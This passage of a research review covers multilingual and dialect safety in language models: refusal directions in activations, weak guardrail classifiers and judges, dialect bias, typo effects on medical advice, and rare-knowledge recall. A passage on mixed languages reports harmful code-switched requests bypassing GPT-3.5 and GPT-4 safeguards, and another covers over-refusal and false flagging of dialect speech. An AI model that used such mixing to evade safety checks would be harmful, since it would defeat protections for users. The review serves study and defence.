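The researchers then scored requests in the other languages and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the weakest cases, including some where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm but often do not refuse.

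Strengthening the signal by adding some of *v* to the activations restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusals. A high AUC alone would not show that, because researchers can sometimes read information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use.

It is less certain that the direction represents harm itself. The harmful requests came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject and style. The score might partly reflect whether a request mentions crime. A harder test would include harmless questions on the same subjects, such as how banks detect false names. The researchers also tested harmful requests from other collections, and their best classifier for Gemma still did well,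 but the harmless requests still came from the original set or were translated from it.

### How much of the English signal carries over

Oppong and colleagues asked whether the step from harmless to harmful in an African language goes in the same direction as the step in English. They tested Mistral, Llama and Qwen models in Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they subtracted the average activations of harmless texts from those of harmful requests. With *r*<sub>en</sub> for the result in English and *r*<sub>L</sub> for the result in the other language, the retained component is

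*R* = 100 × (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>L</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>)

A value of 100% means that the step in the other language goes as far in the English direction as the English step does. At 0% the two steps are at right angles, and a negative value means that the other step goes partly in the opposite direction. These results are for literal translations and all come from layer 16.

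| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. Rewording the requests to suit local culture changed no value by more than about three percentage points. Oppong and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in these languages mostly fail to reach the region that the models associate with harm in English.

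A model with a low value may still have information about harm in that language. Suppose that, in a simplified two-dimensional space, the English step is (10, 0) and the Amharic step is (1, 6). The retained component is 10%, but the Amharic step is more than six units long, so harmful and harmless requests could still be easy to tell apart in another direction.

The choice of texts may also have lowered the results. The harmless English texts came from a set of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the others from general instruction sets. Each step therefore includes differences in topic and style as well as harm. Suppose harm moves the activations by one unit in the same direction in English and Amharic, and the choice of texts adds a shift of three units in each language. Suppose also that these two shifts are at right angles to the harm direction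 and to each other. Then *r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>L</sub> is 1 and *r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub> is 1² + 3², or 10, so the retained component is 10% even though the harm signal is identical in both languages. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by translating one set of harmful and harmless requests into every language.

The study is also weaker on whether the models understood the requests. Its text cites a Swahili exchange, in which Mistral offered to find a buyer for stolen goods, as proof that the model understood the request but failed to refuse it, but the note beneath that example describes the model's understanding as limited.

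### Can both findings be true?

Both measures depend on the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests when we score every request along the English direction. The retained component is this gap in the other language divided by the gap in English. The AUC depends on how large the gap is compared with the spread of scores within each group. Neither measure shows whether the scores are high enough to trigger a refusal.

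In the invented cases below, scores follow a bell curve and the model refuses any request that scores above 7.

| Case | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Spread (standard deviation) | Retained component | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% | 0.998 | 93% |
| All scores lower | −3 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 0.998 | 16% |
| Scores squeezed together | 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.92 | 0% |
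| Order reversed | 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −6% | 0.19 | 0% |

The squeezed case fits both studies' results, because a small retained component can occur with a high AUC. The reversed case can't fit both, because the AUC will almost never be high when harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. But Oppong and colleagues report negative retained components for Qwen in Amharic and Swahili, and Aziz and colleagues could read harm from Qwen's activations in both languages. The two studies must therefore have measured different things for Qwen in those languages.

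The two studies used different texts, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. They also used different layers, but for Qwen these were the adjacent layers 15 and 16, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. Calculating the retained component on the matched requests that Aziz and colleagues used would show how much the choice of texts matters.

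*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) provides some evidence on this by using matched translations with a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the layer chosen for English, the harmful directions for Tajik and Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia, were nearly at right angles to the English one, so mismatched texts can't be the only reason for low carry-over. The directions agreed better in other layers, with the best match for Bashkir at about layers 35 to 40 instead of 30, which means that testing only one layer can miss a signal that appears in others.

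Ivanova also used the silhouette score to measure how clearly harmful and harmless requests form separate groups. The score compares each point's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means clear separation, and one near 0 means overlap. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. These low scores are compatible with a high AUC because the silhouette score uses distances in every direction, while the AUC uses only the direction that best separates the groups.

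The evidence for a readable but weak signal is better, because it comes from matched requests and because strengthening the signal restored refusals. It doesn't rule out that models also represent harm less well in some languages, and the balance between the two explanations probably varies by model. All three studies used small open models, since outside researchers can't read the activations of commercial ones.

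The behaviour of commercial models gives indirect evidence of how they refuse requests. Zhang and colleagues analysed which harmful requests these models handled safely and found that one factor accounted for most of the pattern, 7.4 times as much as the next factor. A model that refused one type of harmful request generally refused others. This fits a single shared refusal signal, though the evidence was weaker on a second set of requests. The analysis can't show whether such a signal is too weak to trigger refusals in Amharic.

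### Recalibrating the signal

If harmful requests in a language score too low, a different threshold might help. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the ten high-resource languages, then adjusted it for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method strengthens the harm signal inside the model, without retraining the model.

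They compared the method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier techniques that also adjust activations while a model runs, and gave all three the same examples. The main measure was the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, averaged over three models and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
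| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Recalibration | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The gap matters because a model could refuse every harmful request by refusing everything. By this measure, neither earlier method did better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer's gap of 6.8 points is partly due to the data used for it in this comparison. With the data its developers released, its gap averages about 29 points, still below that of the unmodified models.

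The local examples mattered most for Llama. The method reduced Llama's gap from 26.6 to 19.0 points without them, but raised it to 41.5 with them. For Gemma, examples in one low-resource language usually helped about as much in another, which would make it easier to cover many languages. Llama's gains transferred less well between languages.

About a third of harmful requests still got no refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had usually mislabelled these as harmless. In Qwen, it had usually labelled them correctly, but the model still did not refuse after the adjustment. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful Amharic requests rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, but another 52.1% got no refusal even though the classifier had labelled them harmful, so recalibration alone can't fix those. Some of the replies counted as failures to refuse may have been gibberish, because the study's judge was told to count garbled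 text that way.

The method had almost no effect on general knowledge in the four languages the researchers could check. It requires access to the model's activations, so an outside tester can't apply it to ChatGPT.

### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier could catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse, provided it works in the language of the request. According to their developers, PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, notes that the training data for such tools relies heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Even the longer list seems to leave out Amharic and Yoruba. Neither appeared when Aziz and colleagues compared judges in the languages each tool supports, and PolyGuard had no results for any of their low-resource languages.

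A language on the list may still get poor protection. Sabadin and colleagues tested both tools in 11 languages on examples that native speakers had written or checked. The tools had to distinguish hateful statements without slurs or swearing from similar-looking harmless ones, such as quoting an insult to criticise it. The researchers compared the tools with native speakers, whose balanced accuracy is the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless examples. For a yes-or-no decision, this equals the AUC. The table gives six of the languages, with results for the larger Qwen3Guard model.

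| Language | Qwen3Guard (AUC) | PolyGuard (AUC) | Native speakers | Hate missed by Qwen3Guard | Hate missed by PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 9% | 1% |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 9% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 24% | 6% |
| French | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 12% | 5% |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 77% | 40% |

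Both tools were close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi typed with Latin letters, although PolyGuard's 17 languages include Arabic and Hindi. French is an exception because the native speakers disagreed about many of the harmless examples. A larger model didn't help the weakest languages much. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the larger one raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi.

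The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of harmless examples in Hindi, its lowest rate in any language, because it flagged so few Hindi examples overall, including harmful ones. A company that checked only how often it blocked innocent users would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers got the best service.

The test is limited because developers built these tools to check requests to chatbots, not hate speech, and because the examples differ between languages. Sabadin and colleagues are also connected to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour. Still, the larger Qwen3Guard's miss rate for hate speech was 55 percentage points higher in Arabic than in English. In a test of this size, chance would explain a gap of only about 20 points between the best and worst of ten languages. None of the 11 languages is low-resource, so the results may understate the problem for Amharic.

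Better training data can help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore whose developers found that adding simple translations to its training data made it worse. CultureGuard, whose developers adapted its training examples to local cultures, did better outside English than models trained on translations. Building such data for hundreds of languages would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on machine translations into 13 high-resource ones, in the hope that the rest will benefit from their similarity to those 13.

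Another option is to translate each message into English and classify the translation. In a study from the same review, this worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. The weak point is then the translation program, which must preserve whatever made the message harmful.

### Judges with the same blind spot

The automatic judge in a study has the same difficulties as a guardrail classifier, but its errors are harder to notice because they change the figures that would reveal a problem.

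When a model gives a nonsensical reply in Amharic, its safety score depends on how the judge classifies that reply. Aziz and colleagues counted such replies as failures to refuse, which makes the model look less safe. A judge that looks for harmful content will call them harmless, which makes the model look safer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured the second effect in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Harmful replies fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, while refusals stayed at about 25%. Failed replies, such as unusable text, rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the models appeared safer without refusing more often. In the commercial models, most replies that the judge called harmless were real refusals in every language.

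Judges also disagree about intelligible text. Aziz and colleagues had three models mark the same Llama replies to harmful requests in Korean. GPT-4o-mini counted 50.5% as refusals, Qwen3Guard 57.5% and PolyGuard 95.6%. Both guard models support Korean, a mid-resource language, yet Llama could look either unreliable or almost perfectly safe depending on the judge.

Human reviewers agreed with 97% of GPT-4o-mini's marks in Swahili but only 88% in Burmese. GPT-4o-mini found 146 refusals where the reviewers found 127, so the real refusal rate in low-resource languages may be even lower than 43.9%. The reviewers had machine translations of the replies to help them, so translation errors could also have affected their check.

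Many studies have weaker checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work that relies on automatic judges, including a study with no human evaluation. In another study, agreement between GPT-4o and people on text quality was 0.03, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The risk is greatest when the judge and the guardrail have the same weaknesses. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 unsafe replies in Amharic and its guardrail blocks 60 of them. A judge that also recognises 60% of unsafe replies, but makes unrelated mistakes, would find 24 of the remaining 40. A judge built on the same model as the guardrail might miss all 40, and the study would report no unsafe replies. The two guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested come from different teams, but both were weakest in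 Arabic and Hindi. The PolyGuard version in that test is also built on a Qwen model, so using one tool to check the other would give less reassurance than their different names suggest.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) partly tested whether the language of the replies affected the judgments by translating every reply into English and judging the translations as well. The differences between languages remained. When translation changes the results, as it did for Claude Sonnet's Yoruba replies, it can be hard to tell which result is right.

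Oppong and colleagues measured refusals without judges by calculating how likely a model was to produce one of several standard refusal phrases, such as the Swahili *samahani* ("sorry"). For Swahili, the average probability was about 0.2%. Aziz and colleagues used different requests and found that Qwen refused 23% of them in Swahili and Llama refused 39%. A fixed list of phrases probably misses many refusals. For example, when asked in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, Llama replied that it could not open bank accounts but did not say sorry.

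## Dialects, mixed languages and irregular writing

Safety and accuracy also vary within a language. Even English has a long tail of dialects, misspellings and messages that mix languages. Message counts by language include Moroccan Arabic under Arabic and African American English under English, so the ratios of real use to testing can't show whether testers try either dialect.

### Writing the same message twice

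Researchers study these forms with matched pairs. They write the same content in standard and non-standard form, send both versions to the same model and compare the answers. If the content is the same, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the form. A single difference is weak evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.

Sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to text. It uses 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

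The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. The adjective's association with the dialect is the average, over all pairs, of

log [*P*(adjective | dialect version) / *P*(adjective | standard version)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the adjective with the dialect.

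### Prejudice without any mention of race

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The adjectives the older models linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen for African Americans in a 1933 survey.

The researchers then invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures combine the matched pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, but the two sets gave similar results overall.

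Training with human feedback made the stereotypes that models expressed about African Americans more favourable when the prompt named the group. On a scale from −2 to 2, favourability rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. When the dialect was the only clue, favourability was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that chance could explain. Asking GPT-3.5 directly about African Americans would therefore have missed the negative stereotypes that the dialect still triggered.

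These models are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same tweet pairs, with each model rating the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. It reports the gap as Cohen's *d*, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

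When the models rated one tweet at a time, they still favoured standard English, but mostly by small to moderate amounts. The effect size was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was and under 0.2 for determination. When both versions of a tweet appeared in one prompt, most gaps widened, and DeepSeek's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. This matters most where a company uses a model to rank people, such as job applicants.

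Kondapally and colleagues also labelled each tweet with its dialect and found that this often increased the bias. They say this contradicts the earlier finding about overt prejudice, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while the newer study attached a label to a tweet the model could already read. The labels also increased bias mainly in side-by-side comparisons. When shown one tweet at a time, DeepSeek and Llama were less biased with the label than without it. The retest therefore shows that covert prejudice persists in newer models, but gives little evidence about how they describe a named group.

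### Asking for help in dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on subjects such as politics and religion, and asked them to respond in one sentence. Some instructions were in African American English or Singlish, Singapore's local English. Others were in standard English and stated that the user was, for example, a Black man.

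Refusals became more common when the user was said to be Black, but dialect wording nearly eliminated them. Answers to the dialect versions were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, though more negative, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", which is misleading because the prompts were openings such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and completing such a harmless sentence serves the user better than refusing.

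The dialect wording is also doubtful. A language model helped draft it, and the African American English version contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like a typing error. Only the instruction was in dialect, so the result shows that a few dialect markers can change refusals, but not how the models treat people who write whole messages in dialect.

### Arabic and Indonesian

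Most Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in conversation and Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,270 harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. The models' safety rankings were roughly the same in every variety. But a model's score in standard Arabic did not predict whether dialect would make it more or less safe, or by how much.

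An overall score can also hide a change in one type of harm. Suppose a model's overall unsafe rate is two percentage points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic, but its rate for requests about self-harm is five points higher. The change for self-harm then differs from the overall change by seven points. Abdelnasser and colleagues calculated this difference for each type of harm and found some that got worse without the overall score showing it.

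Classifiers can have trouble with dialect as well. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. They trained a classifier on most of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 0.85 in Moroccan Arabic and 0.95 to 0.97 in the other five varieties.

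Each regional team wrote its own prompts, so some sets may be easier than others. In Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian Arabic, every harmless example comes from the adult-content category, which gives the classifier a strong hint. The Moroccan set has harmless examples about self-harm, violence and harassment, which are harder to tell from harmful ones. The standard and Syrian sets have such examples too, but the classifier scored 0.96 on them, so Moroccan Arabic does seem to be a real weakness. The collection has more Moroccan examples than Egyptian ones, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason.

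Zaghouani and colleagues also sent 500 of the harmful prompts to seven chatbot models. An automatic judge marked only 0.2% to 4.6% of the replies as unsafe, which suggests that dialect alone doesn't defeat these models' safety training. But the judge agreed with a human on only 77.7% of a sample of replies, and the researchers think the true rates are higher.

Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 requests for *IndoSafety* in formal and colloquial Indonesian and in three regional languages, Minangkabau, Javanese and Sundanese. The table shows the unsafe rates of five of the ten models they tested. The last three in the table were built for Indonesia or South-East Asia.

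| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Minangkabau | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | not tested | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| SEA-LION | 11.0% | 14.0% | not tested | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 32.8% | not tested | 39.2% | 35.6% |

Eight of the ten models were less safe in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, but usually by no more than three percentage points, or 15 of the 500 requests. Sailor2 was safer in colloquial Indonesian. The regional languages made a larger difference, especially for SahabatAI. Although it was built for Indonesia, its unsafe rate in Sundanese was more than twice its rate in formal Indonesian.

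The averages also hide differences between replies to the same request in different varieties. Of the requests that got an unsafe reply from SahabatAI in at least one of two varieties, only about a third got one in both. Some of that variation is probably due to chance. "Unsafe" is a broad label here and includes presenting the supernatural as scientific fact.

Azmi and colleagues then trained Sailor2 on about 2,000 safe replies in formal Indonesian. Its rate of unsafe replies fell to 7% in formal Indonesian, 6% in colloquial Indonesian and 9% in both Javanese and Sundanese. GPT-4o both wrote the training replies and judged the results, which may have exaggerated the improvement, but the fall is large. Developers may therefore not need separate training data for every variety.

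*LoraxBench* (2025) explains that Javanese speakers use a formal vocabulary with parents or bosses and a casual one with friends, so "me" is *kula* in formal Javanese and *aku* in casual Javanese. IndoSafety has only one Javanese version of each request, so it can't show whether the choice of vocabulary matters.

### Mixed languages and borrowed alphabets

Code-switching, or mixing languages or dialects within a message or conversation, is normal in much of Africa and Asia. It is also a way to attack a model. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, in an experiment, harmful requests in mixed languages bypassed GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. The results depended on how different the languages were and on the prompt's structure.

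Both models are old, and the requests were attacks. People who grow up with two languages switch between them habitually, while an attacker can choose whatever mixture makes the model fail. The figures therefore don't show how often a bilingual user would get an unsafe reply by accident. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that most safety tests contain no mixed-language text.

Better training data can help with mixed text too. LionGuard 2, a guardrail classifier for Singapore, was trained on Singlish examples that mix several languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it did better than commercial moderation services across 17 sets of tests.

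People also write languages in an alphabet other than the usual one. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, where the word for "not" might be *nahi*, *nahin* or *nai*. A tokenizer turns each spelling into different tokens, so the model has to learn that they mean the same thing. The two guardrail classifiers that Sabadin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on Hindi in Latin letters. The test didn't include the same sentences in Hindi's own script, so the results don't show how much the alphabet contributed to the poor performance.

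### Typing errors and tone in medical questions

Irregular writing can affect a chatbot's advice even when the question is harmless and in English. In *The Medium is the Message*, an MIT study, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment. Some changes were mechanical, such as typing errors or extra spaces. For others, a language model rewrote the message to sound more uncertain or more colourful, with words such as "wow" and "really".

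The researchers gave GPT-4 and three other models about 60 questions from invented cancer patients, whose medical summaries GPT-4 had written, and about 150 health questions from Reddit. They recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, and compared some replies with clinicians' answers. To allow for chance, they also sent the original messages again and subtracted the changes this produced in the replies. The table shows the remaining increases in percentage points.

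| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed wrongly to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Typing errors mostly made the advice less stable, with little overall shift towards less care. Writing in lower case changed the advice slightly less often, but nearly always towards staying at home. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem. The models also wrongly steered women away from seeing a clinician more often than they did men.

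In a second test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Seven alterations each reduced accuracy by about 5 to 9 percentage points. Changes as different as swapping the patient's gender and adding typing errors had similar effects, so part of the drop may come from something else in the procedure.

*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) is more positive. It reports that language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier software, though they can still misunderstand rare dialect phrases. Both points can be true, because a model may understand a misspelled message and still give different advice than it would if the message were spelled correctly.

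### Ordinary speech flagged as harmful

Too much caution can also harm dialect speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The problem came partly from the people who had labelled the training examples. Labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

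Reclaimed slurs cause similar mistakes. In another test, four systems recognised only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights," though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

Making a classifier less sensitive would reduce these false alarms but let through more of the abuse aimed at the same people. Reducing both errors requires better examples, which some training methods make scarcer. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that automatic filters remove much African American English from training text, leaving it in at most 0.18% of documents in major collections.

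A product can make both kinds of error at once. Its guardrail classifier might block a harmless message in dialect, while the model behind it is less likely to refuse a harmful request in that dialect. A study that tests only the classifier or only the model will give a misleading picture of the product.

### Bias or ambiguity?

A different answer to a non-standard message would be reasonable if the message were harder to understand or had lost information. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether this explained the stereotypes by repeating the experiment with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against irregular text could adequately explain them. Larger models were also better at processing African American English but showed more covert prejudice, when they should have shown less if poor comprehension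 were the cause.

The mechanical changes in the medical study best answer the objection. Putting a message in lower case leaves nearly every word as clear as before, yet it moved the advice towards less care. The colourful versions are weaker evidence because the model that rewrote the messages might have changed how serious the symptoms sounded.

Another control is to give people the same altered messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. It reports that changes of style and gender affected the models' decisions more than the students'. If the changes had only made the messages ambiguous, they should have affected the students just as much.

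This comparison is less convincing because they used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent but has a mutual information of zero, because its answers never vary. The models almost never recommended managing at home, which may partly explain their low scores on that question. Counting changed answers would be a fairer test.

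### Why one answer looks normal

A chatbot's user normally sees the reply to only one version of a message, so it is hard to notice when the way the message was written made the reply worse. If someone describes chest pain in lower case and is advised to rest at home, the reply may look polite and plausible. The user would see the fault only by sending the same message with capital letters and being advised to see a doctor. Twitter users, by contrast, could spot the bias in the site's picture-cropping software because one picture could contain both a white and a Black face.

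Even a tester who sends both versions will learn little from one pair. In the invented trials, the conviction rates differed by 6.6 percentage points. A tester would need about 800 independent answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Matched pairs can reduce that number, but it would still be far more than a hobbyist is likely to try. Pasting both versions into one conversation could distort the result, because Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison increases the bias.

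People who write in dialect every day are the most likely to encounter these faults, but they have little reason to resend a message in standard English. If they did and got a better answer, they might think the improvement was due to chance.

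## Rare subjects, local circumstances and unusual combinations

A message in perfect standard English can still belong to the long tail because of its subject, the place it concerns or the number of unusual circumstances it combines.

### Why models get rare facts wrong

A language model learns by slightly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, as it processes training text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A fact that appears ten times gets about a thousandth of the adjustment of one that appears 10,000 times, and later text can overwrite that small adjustment. A model can also do fairly well in training by guessing. If a text mentions someone born in eighteenth-century France, the model can predict that the person was a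 peasant without learning who it was. Its mistakes about rare facts therefore tend to be plausible.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

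People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model on a training set from which they had deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, most of which the original model had also got wrong.

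Accuracy improved with model size, but so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on the rare questions. Giving the model a relevant passage to read helped far more.

### Stored but hard to recall

That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and separated storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it without that passage, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at that club.

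GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table compares Gemini's results for the most-read and least-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The recall figures cover only facts Gemini had stored.

| | Most-read pages | Least-read pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

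Reasoning before answering therefore removes much of the gap. It also helps with reverse questions. This may matter in medicine, where reference works list the symptoms under each disease but a patient starts from the symptoms. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the difference shrank to two percentage points.

Every fact in this test has a Wikipedia page, so even the facts with the least-read pages are better documented than much of what people need to know. GPT-5.6 is newer than the models Calderon and colleagues tested, yet it answered only 28 of the 100 Nigerian statistics questions correctly in English.

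### Rare diseases

Rare diseases each affect fewer than one person in 2,000, but there are more than 7,000 of them, and together they affect over 300 million people. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the symptoms and genes linked to 10,892 diseases. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, named over 60% of the known genes but did badly on symptoms. The researchers scored each symptom list by dividing the number of symptoms it shared with the reference list by the number that appeared on either. Lists of 15 and 10 symptoms that share two would score 2/23, or 0.09. The median was below 0.10 for every model. This method counts a closely related symptom as a miss. When the researchers gave credit for related terms, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 reached about 0.55.

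Diagnosis also gets harder as diseases get rarer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies, most of them using GPT-4 or models of similar age. The table shows how often models without extra tools ranked the right disease first. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than one person in a million.

| Collection of cases | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Right disease ranked first |
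|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32% to 46% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16% to 20% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 20% to 24% |

RareBench and MAC Medline have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases but very different results, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. RareBench often includes several patients with the same disease, while each MAC Medline case involves a different disease. Nearly all the pooled results may also be too high, because the cases could have been in the models' training data.

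Looking things up helps a lot if the system searches well. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 150 cases of diseases they could not match to Orphanet, a major catalogue of rare diseases. Alone, the model ranked the right disease first in 6.0% of cases, and a better prompt didn't help. With access to medical databases and research papers, it reached 30.7%. When it also followed a written procedure for gathering and weighing evidence, which clinicians had helped refine, it reached 60.7%.

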